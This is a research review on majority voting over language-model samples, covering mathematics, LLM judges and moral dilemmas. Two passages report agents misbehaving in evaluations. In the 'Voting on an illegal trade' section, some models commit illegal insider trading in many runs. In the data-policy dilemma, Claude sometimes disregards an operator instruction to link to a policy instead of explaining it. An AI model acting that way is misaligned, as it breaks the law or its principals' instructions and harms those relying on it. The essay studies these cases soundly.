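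Voting often makes even weak models more accurate at mathematics without anything to check the answers, but it can make some models less accurate. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) tested small models on two sets of problems, where they got 10% to 39% right at temperature zero. Voting over five samples raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, a compressed model with half a billion parameters lost three points on the harder set.

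Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' own mathematics data are consistent with this. They drew 200 samples on each of 128 competition problems. The most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the problems, depending on the model, so a plain vote would have been right on at least 74%. On the problems where the vote failed, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong samples. They present this as evidence that errors are concentrated, but a wrong answer can win the vote only if many samples give it, so looking only at failed votes selects for concentrated errors.

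A verifier can find one correct solution among a hundred wrong ones, whereas a vote finds the correct answer only if it is the most common one. Whether the correct answer is the most common depends on the model and the question, not on whether a verifier is available.

### Losing on most questions while the average rises

Bahuguna's study avoids several of these problems. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level, four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, reasoned in writing before they answered. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question at temperature 0.7 and, for each question, compared the accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over all 64.

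| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy with one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy with a vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting made the models less accurate on most questions but slightly more accurate on average, because the gains were larger than the losses. For example, a model might be right 10% of the time on six questions, 60% of the time on two, and always on another two. One sample per question would score 38% on average. A vote over very many samples would lose ten points on each of the first six questions, if a wrong answer is the most common one on each, and gain 40 points on each of the next two, raising the average to 40%.

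The share of questions that lose accuracy makes voting look more harmful than it is. If a model is right 5% of the time on a question, a vote takes that to almost zero, and Bahuguna counts the question as harmed, though a single answer would nearly always have been wrong anyway. On a hard test, most questions that a vote gets wrong will count as harmed, because a single sample is occasionally right on most of them. Qwen's vote was wrong about 63% of the time, not much more than the 56.6% of questions that lost accuracy. Average accuracy is the better measure for anyone who wants as many right answers as possible.

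However, the average results give little reason to vote. Bahuguna formed hypotheses on 47 of the questions and tested them on the other 151. Qwen scored 31.8% on those 151 with either one sample or 64. Its small gain on the full set came from the 47 earlier questions, which were easier for it. Llama improved from 25.2% to 30.5% on the 151 questions, but its one-sample score was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

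### Whether agreement shows which votes to trust

Voting would be more useful if people could tell which questions it helps on and which it hurts on. Bahuguna calculated that using the best number of samples for each question could raise Qwen's accuracy to 48.6%. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because Bahuguna used the same data to choose the number of samples and to score the results. Still, there was clearly room to improve on using the same number of samples for every question.

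The obvious signal is agreement among the samples. Bahuguna tested a procedure that draws eight samples and accepts their majority answer if at least three-quarters agree, and otherwise takes a vote of 64. Qwen scored 36.8% with this procedure and 36.9% when it always used 64 samples. The procedure used about 40 samples per question on average, so it saved computing time without improving accuracy.

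Ding (2026) examined agreement on a larger scale in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysing 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate computing course had collected from three OpenAI models. Each vote used 50 samples. The next table combines Ding's results on GPQA Diamond with Bahuguna's. High agreement means at least 80% for the OpenAI models and at least 75% for the other two.

| Model | Votes with high agreement | Wrong among all votes | Wrong among votes with high agreement |
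|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 69% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 63% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 48% |

High agreement usually made a correct answer more likely but did not come close to guaranteeing one. It was no help for Llama 3 8B, whose high-agreement votes were wrong slightly more often than its votes overall. Among the three OpenAI models, it was least useful for GPT-4.1, the largest, which reached high agreement on most questions and was wrong on almost half of those. Accepting only its high-agreement answers would have cut the error rate by just four percentage points. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason made high agreement a better sign of a correct answer, but 28% of its high-agreement answers were still wrong.

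The course members wrote their own prompts, which could have affected the comparison, so Ding repeated part of it with one fixed prompt and 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's (89% compared with 82%), but both models answered 48% of the questions correctly. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement came from a preference for an option's position in the list, regardless of the question.

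Agreement predicted correctness better on the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on the science questions. The correlation between agreement and a correct majority was 0.31 to 0.59 on the AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions. One likely reason is that samples are less likely to agree by chance on a wrong number than on a wrong option out of four. Moral dilemmas with two possible verdicts are closer to the science questions in this respect.

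Bahuguna could not explain why agreement failed as a guide. An earlier version of the paper attributed the failure to a general mismatch between confidence and correctness, but the current version withdraws that explanation. The paper also tested the average uncertainty of each token in the reasoning. This failed because the answer was only one of about 600 tokens, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

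### How wrong answers come to agree

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement on wrong answers can be explained only by a link between the samples. They took every vote whose winner was wrong and recorded the share of samples that had chosen that winner. They estimated how often the model gave each answer from other votes on the same question, then simulated independent samples with those probabilities. Finally, they compared the level of agreement in the real votes with that in the simulated votes whose winner was also wrong.

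For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both the science questions and the AIME. If a model chooses B, a wrong option, 85% of the time, about 27 of 32 independent samples will choose B. This agreement requires only the model's fixed tendency on that question, not any influence between samples.

The simulation reproduced less of the agreement in Ding's data from the GPT-4.1 models, with 81% to 93% on science questions and 59% to 78% on the AIME. Differences between the course members' prompts may account for the rest, since a leaning estimated from one person's prompt could be a poor match for another's. When Zhang and colleagues let the leaning vary from one vote to the next, the simulated samples on the AIME agreed more than the real ones. The open-weight models all received one fixed prompt per test, which may be why the simpler simulation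 was enough for them.

In the same data, even a near-unanimous vote sometimes changed with the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of votes by GPT-4.1 mini on the same science question, the winning answers differed 40% of the time, and still differed 17% of the time when at least 98% of the samples had agreed.

These results help explain why a model's answers can agree and still be wrong, but not why the model leans towards a wrong answer. Its training data may repeat a misconception, or the question may resemble an easier one with a different answer. Zhang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification", which seems right for the kind of questions they studied. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the model's strong leanings have been correct on similar questions, which someone can learn only from questions with known answers.

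### Grading the same text several times

Voting has done better when models grade text. Researchers often use a language model to judge other models' writing because human judges are slow and expensive. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models decide whether summaries agreed with their source articles. In one example, the correct label is "inconsistent" because the article describes a white humpback whale swimming along the east coast of Australia, while the summary says that someone has captured a whale off the Western Isles.

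Each model judged every summary three times with the same prompt. The table compares the judgments with human labels. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average a judge's accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries so that the more common kind doesn't dominate.

| Judge | One run | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
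| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The vote beat a single run for all three judges, by 1.2 to 2.5 points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 it also beat the best of the three runs. Setting the temperature to zero made the judges perfectly repeatable but slightly less accurate, so the most consistent procedure was again not the most accurate. Here, though, the vote was more accurate than the temperature-zero answer, an advantage that prompting for a bare yes or no largely rules out.

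The task probably explains much of the success. Everything a judge needs is in the article and the summary, so knowledge missing from the training data matters less. Many errors are likely to be oversights, such as missing a changed place name, and a judge may overlook a detail on one reading and catch it on the next. Majority voting is well suited to removing such errors.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also studied more subjective judgments, asking models to rate summaries for qualities such as fluency and to say which of two chatbot conversations was better. Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations, so voting could have changed many of its verdicts. But they report the gain from voting only for factual consistency, which is the easiest of their tasks to check, and the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

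In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how many trials a stable grade requires. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of answers to 29 tasks in areas including writing, coding and ethics, and each model repeated every comparison 50 times. Yagubyan then drew smaller random sets of these trials and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50.

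| | Trials for a 90% match | Trials for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 3 | 11 |
| Tasks with little disagreement | 1 | 3 |
| Tasks with more disagreement | 15 | More than 50 |

A single trial matched the 50-trial verdict 86.6% of the time on average, so three trials are a reasonable precaution in routine grading, and eleven are better if a mistake would be serious. But tasks differed sharply. Fourteen of the 29 needed hardly any repetition, while even 50 trials weren't enough for a 95% match on the other 15.

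These figures measure only stability, since Yagubyan had no human judgments of the same answers. Yagubyan estimates that a single trial on each of 100 comparisons would give about 14 "incorrect" outcomes, meaning outcomes that differ from the judge's own majority. Some of those majorities may have reflected no real difference in quality. When the judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between paired answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Repeated trials can produce a clear winner even between equally good answers, because any slight bias will show up in a large enough vote.

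The verdicts also depended on the wording of the instructions. Yagubyan rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning and repeated ten of the tasks with each judge. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 cases. In those cases, someone who ran 50 trials with only one of the prompts could have been confident of the verdict without discovering that the other prompt led to a different one.

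### Tests on stronger models

Few published tests of voting use the strongest models of 2026. The closest ones mostly use questions with answer keys, and they suggest voting helps less as models improve. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found gains of under 2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On competition mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became less accurate beyond 15 samples. Drawing 20 samples costs about 20 times as much as drawing one, and most of that expense went to confirming answers the models already had right.

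Part of the reason is that little room remains for improvement. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested models on 1,037 LSAT practice questions, which cover logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Answering each question once, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.6% and Claude Opus 4 97.9%. Ku found no meaningful benefit from voting over five answers. GPT-5 missed only about a dozen questions with a single answer, so even a perfect voting rule could have gained little.

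Reasoning makes wrong answers cluster more tightly, so they are harder to outvote. But *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that reasoning also made the models wrong less often and reduced by a factor of 2.7 the number of problems on which the spread of answers could decide the vote. The overall effect on the benefit of voting was too small to measure reliably. Voting at first appeared to help models without reasoning three times as much as models with it, but the difference disappeared after a correction for how much room each had to improve.

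Cost is one obstacle to better tests. Bahuguna tried to repeat the science experiment with three reasoning models on a small budget. One was unavailable from the provider, and another finished its answer only 65% of the time, even with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The third used its full limit of 4,096 tokens on reasoning and returned no answer. Scoring only the finished answers would have been misleading, since questions that need less reasoning are probably easier.

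More recent models can still be consistently wrong. In a smaller, exploratory check of three Claude models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.7, Ding again found high agreement on wrong answers. Bahuguna describes a test of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 that reworded each financial question instead of drawing repeated samples. The models answered correctly about nine times in ten. Of their errors, 60% came from questions on which a model's answers were at least 80% consistent. More than three-quarters of those errors were identical in every wording, so a majority vote could not have corrected them.

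## What does voting change in a model's moral verdicts?

### How often identical runs disagree

Voting can change a moral verdict only when a model's samples disagree, and on everyday conflicts most models usually give the same verdict each time. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven older models 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum. Each model chose one of five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or the post leaves out too much to judge. The models judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged each one twice.

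Different models often reached different verdicts. In one post, the writer refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the writer, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 sided with her, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed nobody, and Gemma blamed both sisters. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post because it produced an unusually wide split.

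They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A model that nearly always gives the same verdict can have a low alpha even if its runs usually match, because many of those matches would be expected by chance. If p_k is the share of posts that receive verdict k, two runs agree with probability of about 1 − (1 − α)(1 − Σ p_k²). The third column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

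| Model | Alpha between its own runs | Two runs agree (approx.) | Most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.89 | 97% | Other party at fault (87%) |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 94% | Other party at fault (75%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 80% | Nobody at fault (39%) |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.65 | 92% | Other party at fault (88%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 77% | Other party at fault (55%) |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | 68% | Other party at fault (61%) |
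| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 | 78% | Writer at fault (79%) |

Alpha between different models was much lower, at 0.31 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku. Llama 2 and Mistral had negative values with every other model. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79% of posts, compared with 17% for Redditors. Voting over its samples would leave this tendency in place and remove some of the exceptions to it.

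Choices about who should receive a donated kidney varied even less. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. They ran each model through the series 60 times at temperature 1. The share of single answers that differed from the model's most common choice ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A vote over all 60 runs would therefore have changed at most about one answer in sixteen.

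The corresponding figure for people was 17.3%, but it measures disagreement between different people, not how often one person's answer changes. A model's stable choices could also differ from most people's. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, most people favoured the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

### Voting on an illegal trade

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) found much more variation in some models. The study ran an existing scripted scenario, in which an AI agent has an opportunity for illegal insider trading, 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the trade, so a vote would change nothing for them.

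The effect of a vote on the other models would depend on whether they traded in more or less than half of their runs. Qwen3 235B traded in about 30% of runs at temperatures of 0.7 and above. With a majority vote over 51 independent samples, it would trade only about 0.1% of the time. Mistral Small traded in 59% to 76% of runs, depending on the temperature, and the same vote would raise that to at least 90%. If we accept that the agent shouldn't trade illegally, voting would nearly eliminate Qwen's misconduct and make Mistral's more frequent.

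Temperature could even change which action wins the vote. DeepSeek V3.1 traded in 5.3% of runs at temperature zero and 53.3% at 0.6. A majority vote over 51 runs would almost never favour the trade at temperature zero, but would favour it about 68% of the time at 0.6. An agent's action takes many more tokens than a one-word answer, so small changes at each step can add up and change which action is most common.

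The rate of illegal trades varied by 3 to 10 percentage points when all 300 trials were repeated at a fixed temperature, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce this variation. Much of it may be chance, since the highest and lowest of six sets of 300 trials will typically differ by about seven points if a model trades illegally half the time. Even at temperature zero, one run isn't enough to establish what a model will do.

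### Labels and order

Voting smooths out variation between samples from one prompt, but not variation between prompts, so repeating one prompt is a poor test of a model's moral views. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues surveyed 28 models on clear-cut and ambiguous moral scenarios. They asked the same question in several forms and measured how consistent the models' choices were.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) examined variation between prompts using dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups to save. An earlier study had reported preferences such as saving more people, but its scenarios weren't balanced. For example, the option that saved the larger group appeared as "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2". A model that always answered "Case 1", regardless of who was in each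 group, would have seemed to favour larger groups, pets and the elderly.

Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and then made small changes to the prompt. The table shows how often a model's choice of whom to save differed from its choice under the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different separator between sections | 11.5% | 28.2% | 10.9% |
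| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 38.3% | 36.4% | 19.8% |
| Labels swapped, scenarios in the same order | 10.0% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Scenarios swapped, labels in the same order | 78.2% | 43.1% | 19.3% |

Each model answered each version once at temperature 0.6, so sampling noise must account for some of these changes. Llama 3.1 70B changed 10.9% of its answers after a trivial change of separator, and noise probably explains no more than that. It changed over three times as many when the labels were swapped. Mistral seems to have chosen largely by position, since its answers changed far more when the scenarios were swapped than when only the labels were.

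Llama 3.1 70B made the same choice under all sixteen versions of the prompt in 12.6% of the dilemmas. This figure slightly overstates the model's inconsistency, because comparing one version with the other fifteen gives many chances for a change. If each of those fifteen independently changed 10% of the answers, only about 21% of the choices would stay the same under all sixteen.

Suppose a model answers "acceptable" 70% of the time when that option comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second. Votes of 51 samples would then give the following results.

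| | "Acceptable" first | "Acceptable" second |
|---|---|---|
| One sample answers "acceptable" | 70% | 35% |
| A vote of 51 answers "acceptable" | 99.9% | 1.4% |

Single samples from the two orders would agree 44% of the time, but the two votes would agree less than 2% of the time. If the order were chosen at random for each sample, "acceptable" would have an average probability of 52.5%, and a vote of 51 samples would choose it about 64% of the time. That less decisive result better describes a model with almost no overall leaning.

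### Rewriting the whole scenario

Larger changes of wording can have a similar effect. Libert and colleagues wrote three new dilemmas, each in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts. In one, an AI agent detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for legal review. In another, a customer of a financial service asks about its data policy, and the agent has been told to link to the policy instead of explaining it. Nine models answered each version 100 times at temperature 0.7.

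In one dilemma, at one level of seriousness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted 99 percentage points more often under one wording than under another. A vote under either wording would be almost unanimous, but the two verdicts would be opposite. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one comparison. These are the largest gaps across several comparisons, not typical ones, and models can be much steadier on other material, as Madur's reworded scenarios showed.

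Libert and colleagues also scored decisiveness as 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over levels of seriousness, where p is how often the agent acts across all five wordings. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 on the data-policy dilemma, which they interpret as giving opposite verdicts to the same prompt about half the time. But a model can also score low while being consistent under each wording. If it always acts under three wordings and never under the other two, p is 0.6 and decisiveness is only 0.04, even though voting within each wording would change none of its verdicts.

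Real models can show both patterns. Llama 3.3's scores on the data-policy dilemma imply that how often it chose to act under a given wording typically differed by about 22 percentage points from its average across wordings, which was near one half. Voting could therefore make its verdicts much more consistent within each wording, but also lead to opposite verdicts for some wordings.

Stable models could also disagree with one another or fail to respond to new facts. On the data-policy dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always explained the policy, while Kimi K2.6 held back, as instructed, 85% to 90% of the time. Claude sometimes still chose to explain even after the legal team had warned of errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked for the link. Voting would make that response more consistent whenever it was already the more common one.

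Free-form answers can contradict each other too. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, told three open-weight models to reason from one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and asked them three versions of each question. They converted the answers into logical statements and compared them in pairs. The rate of contradiction ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and scenario. Some of the contradictions may have been reasonable, because the versions could emphasise slightly different moral tensions, which can justify different answers.

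### What can move a yes-or-no answer

The words "yes" and "no" can affect a model's answer separately from the moral question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty dilemmas, with about 1.35 million trials at temperature 1. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed the action. A coherent model that answers yes to one question should normally answer no to the other.

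Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the action when "yes" means support, and p₋ the probability that it supports the action when "no" means support. Huang separates the moral leaning from the effect of the wording with two quantities:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1, b = p₊ − p₋.

Here, z is the model's leaning and b is the effect of the answer format. The same calculation works for option order. In the earlier example, with 70% and 35%, z is only 0.05 while b is 0.35, so the order affects the answer much more than the leaning does.

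Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its thinking mode off showed the largest pull. Its average b was −0.91, close to the minimum of −1, so it usually answered "no" whether the question was about approving or opposing. By also reversing the printed order of "yes" and "no", Huang attributed −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to its position. A majority vote would make the model reject both approval and opposition even more consistently.

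A test can miss a bias even if it balances the order and the question. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning off, had an average b of only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced everything else, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. It tended to affirm both that it approved and that it opposed. A pull towards the word "no" may have hidden this tendency in the ordinary yes-or-no test.

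These effects were strongest where the model was nearly undecided. Huang describes the pattern with the equation

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the model's leaning on a dilemma, measured separately with rating scales, m is the pull of the answer format, and s controls how gradually the answer changes as θ changes. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.3. For a strong leaning, with θ at 0.8, the model supports the action 97% of the time in one format and 88% in the other, so votes in both formats will support it. With θ at 0, it supports the action 66% of the time in one format and 34% in the other, and large votes will give opposite verdicts.

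The equation helps explain why voting can look reliable on clear cases but mislead on close ones. The answer format has the most influence when a model doesn't strongly favor any answer. Contested questions don't always produce this situation, since training may have led the model to strongly favor one side.

Free-form answers avoid this problem. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the responses. Both classifiers found a clear commitment in 97.5% of the responses, and they never assigned opposite decisions to a response that both considered clear. The decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the separate ratings. For voting on a moral question, collecting free-form decisions and classifying them would probably work better than asking for yes or no, although the wording of the story could still influence every sample.

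### Where extended reasoning moves verdicts

Extended reasoning can change a model's most common answer, so it could correct an error that voting would repeat. Madur took a majority of three samples from each of five recent models, first with quick answers and then with the provider's thinking mode on. With quick answers, the five models all gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21. The disputed scenarios included torture to stop a bomb, harmless taboo violations, human embryo editing, and autonomous weapons.

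The five models form ten pairs. On the disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 pairs agreed in the quick condition and 6.7 with reasoning. Agreement rose on ten of these scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. Reasoning also led one model to disagree with the others on four of the 79 scenarios where all five had agreed in the quick condition.

In Madur's counts, reasoning changed 25 of about 500 majority verdicts across all models. Four of those changes were on the agreed scenarios, so the other 21 must have been on the disputed ones, where the models had already disagreed. By this estimate, reasoning changed about 20% of the verdicts on disputed scenarios but only 1% on agreed ones.

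It's less clear that reasoning brought the models closer together. Madur selected the disputed scenarios because the models disagreed on them in the quick condition, and some of that disagreement may have been due to chance. A second measurement would then tend to show more agreement even if reasoning did nothing. Likewise, agreement on the scenarios selected for perfect agreement could only stay the same or fall. Over all 100 scenarios, the share of pairs that agreed rose by only about one percentage point. Madur notes that the increase on disputed scenarios would not remain statistically significant after correction for the study's many comparisons.

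More reasoning didn't consistently lead to more changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Gemini 3 Flash used 532, but each changed 1% of its verdicts. GPT-5.5 used 84 tokens and changed 6%, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639 and changed 9%. These differences make it hard to compare the models' thinking modes, and the scenarios have no independent standard for judging whether the changed verdicts were better.

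Reasoning sometimes made verdicts less dependent on irrelevant details. Madur included ten sets of scenarios that varied a characteristic such as nationality, religion or age. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three sets in the quick condition and one with reasoning, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one. These numbers are small, but Huang also found improvements, with reasoning bringing Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no contrast 0.70 closer to zero.

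The improvement was incomplete in other models. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost most of its preference for an answer's position but kept its preference for the word. GPT-5.6-Luna's yes-or-no contrast hardly changed, even though its hidden preference for affirmative verdicts fell from 0.42 to 0.22. When the wording is likely to affect every sample, extra reasoning is therefore a more promising use of computation than extra votes, but it doesn't reliably remove the wording's effect.

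### Where people largely agree

Voting looks more useful on questions that most people would answer the same way. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared how many of a model's runs gave a verdict with the share of Reddit comments that gave it. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude Haiku, verdicts that appeared in more runs generally had more support on Reddit. Llama 2 and Gemma showed no clear relationship, so a model's consistency doesn't always indicate human agreement.

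This comparison is fairly close to a test of voting, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen didn't measure whether a majority of a model's runs matched Redditors better than a single run did. A search found no studies that directly test voting on contested moral questions. A direct test would draw many samples on each question and check whether their majority matches a standard chosen in advance better than single samples do. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on repeated runs, prompt wording and agreement with people.

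Other results also support the view that voting helps on clear questions. The models that Dickerson and colleagues tested generally agreed with most people when patients differed only in age or drinking habits. Oh and Demberg also tried a version of the car scenario in which one option killed people and the other spared everyone. Models usually chose to spare everyone, even when the prompt changed. A vote is likely to remove an occasional bad answer to a question like this.

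Models may agree with people on familiar cases partly from memory. All five of Madur's models permitted diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, a case that philosophers have discussed for decades. Madur warns that the models may have learned the usual answer from training texts. A memorized answer is adequate for someone who only wants to know the conventional view, but it doesn't show that the models can work out an answer to an unfamiliar case.

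Disagreement among samples can still be a useful warning that a verdict may depend on presentation. In their later Reddit study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that if a model's verdict on a post varied between identical runs, it was also more likely to differ after a change in presentation. The correlation was 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the most likely to change.

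Agreement was less reassuring, because about 38% of the posts kept their verdict after trivial edits but changed it when someone retold the events from another point of view. The original verdict in these comparisons was already the majority of three runs, so a small vote hadn't made it robust. A split vote is a good reason for caution, but users should try telling the story differently even when the vote is unanimous.

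### Coherence across many questions

A model can also use its answers to other questions to decide how to answer one of them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested a method of this kind, called Internal Coherence Maximization. It assigns "true" or "false" to a large set of moral claims without using human labels for them. The search looks for labels that predict one another well and don't contradict each other. Roughly, it tries to maximise

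Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions,

where x_i is a claim and y_i is its provisional label. The method starts with a few random labels, proposes changes, and usually keeps those that improve the score. It occasionally accepts a worse score so that it doesn't get stuck with the first fairly coherent set it finds.

Majority voting treats each question separately. If the model judges in most samples that breaking a promise to a friend is fine, that becomes the final verdict, however badly it fits with the model's other answers. Coherence maximization can reverse such a verdict if it fits poorly with the labels on other questions, so it can correct an error that most samples on one question share, provided the model answers related questions better.

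Alizadeh and colleagues tested the method on four models that had not been trained as chatbots. They used a sample of 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments from crowd workers that includes claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." The method matched the human labels at least 81% of the time with every model, and did better than directly asking either the original models or their chatbot versions. The smallest Llama model had scored only slightly above chance when asked directly.

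The method also did well on much of ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios grouped by moral theory. On the everyday morality questions, it raised Mistral 7B's score from 67% to 96% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 65% to 86%. Both models reached only 60% on questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant. The method received no answers to the benchmark's questions, so the models must already have contained a lot of usable information about how people make such judgments.

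It is much harder to infer that the labels are morally correct. Norm Bank's creators released it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard for what people should do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi, a model trained on Norm Bank, was criticized for relying on a narrow group of people and for presenting a description of their views as a source of moral judgment. A model that reproduces the labels may predict conventional opinion very well, including its mistakes.

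The benchmarks also leave out many of the questions on which voting is most doubtful. ETHICS used English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, discarded ambiguous items, and for some questions required at least four of five annotators to agree. High accuracy on the remaining items is good evidence that a model can recover a broad consensus among such people, but it is little evidence about questions that would have divided them.

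Alizadeh and colleagues' test of social bias gives some evidence that coherence can improve on a model's first answers. The test combined statements of human rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "immigrants" or "women". Coherence maximization had an error rate of 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the original models and 9.9% for the chatbots. Some of the errors may have been misunderstandings, since a model that denies that people from North Korea "have the right" to leave their country could be describing their situation, not endorsing it. Error rates were much lower when the statements used "should have the right".

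Coherence alone also can't identify the intended concept. Alizadeh and colleagues note that earlier methods based only on consistency could pick out an irrelevant feature that happened to be consistent. Requiring labels to predict one another helps, but the method still depends on the model representing the intended concept strongly. In the robot's dilemma, a model might coherently favour whoever is younger, whoever is already in distress, or whoever could suffer a worse injury. Each rule could fit hundreds of easier cases on which people agree, so those cases would not settle which rule should decide between the child and the grandparent.

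## What does a single majority answer leave out when people disagree?

### From a 55–45 split to a single verdict

When people largely agree, a majority vote may only remove a model's occasional odd answer. When people disagree, voting can move the model's answers further from human opinion. Suppose 55% of people would have the companion robot help the child and 45% would have it help the grandparent, while a model picks the child in 90% of its samples. A vote over eleven samples will then pick the child more than 99.9% of the time. The last column shows the share of answers that would have to change to match human opinion.

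| | Child | Grandparent | Distance from human opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 45% | 0 points |
| The model's samples | 90% | 10% | 35 points |
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 45 points |

Most of the gap between people's 55–45 split and the single answer arises before the vote, which adds only the last ten points. If the samples had also split 55–45, the vote would have caused the whole gap. Voting therefore discards the most information about disagreement when a model's samples reflect that disagreement well.

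The majority answer is still the best guess at what one randomly chosen person would say, matching that person 55% of the time, compared with 54% for a single sample. Losing the minority answer matters more when many people ask. If a thousand families asked this model about the dilemma and each received one sample, about a hundred would get an answer that favours the grandparent. With a majority vote, almost none would, although 45% of people hold that view.

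### Human and model verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, measured this distance on real dilemmas from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. They had GPT-4o-mini retell the posts in neutral terms. To limit the effect of memorized posts, they kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the model never recognised as forum material. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. Each judgment gave a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a reason. They then asked each model about every dilemma as many times as there were human judgments, at temperature 1, and compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share.

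The models' shares differed from people's by an average of 25 percentage points for the best GPT models and 28 for Claude models. A council that combined answers from several models did slightly better, at 22 points. Models came close to people when at least 90% of people agreed. When people split almost evenly, the gap rose to 34 points for the GPT models and about 30 for the council. Even the best models often defaulted to one verdict on these dilemmas. An earlier version of the paper, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), reports that this verdict was usually "acceptable".

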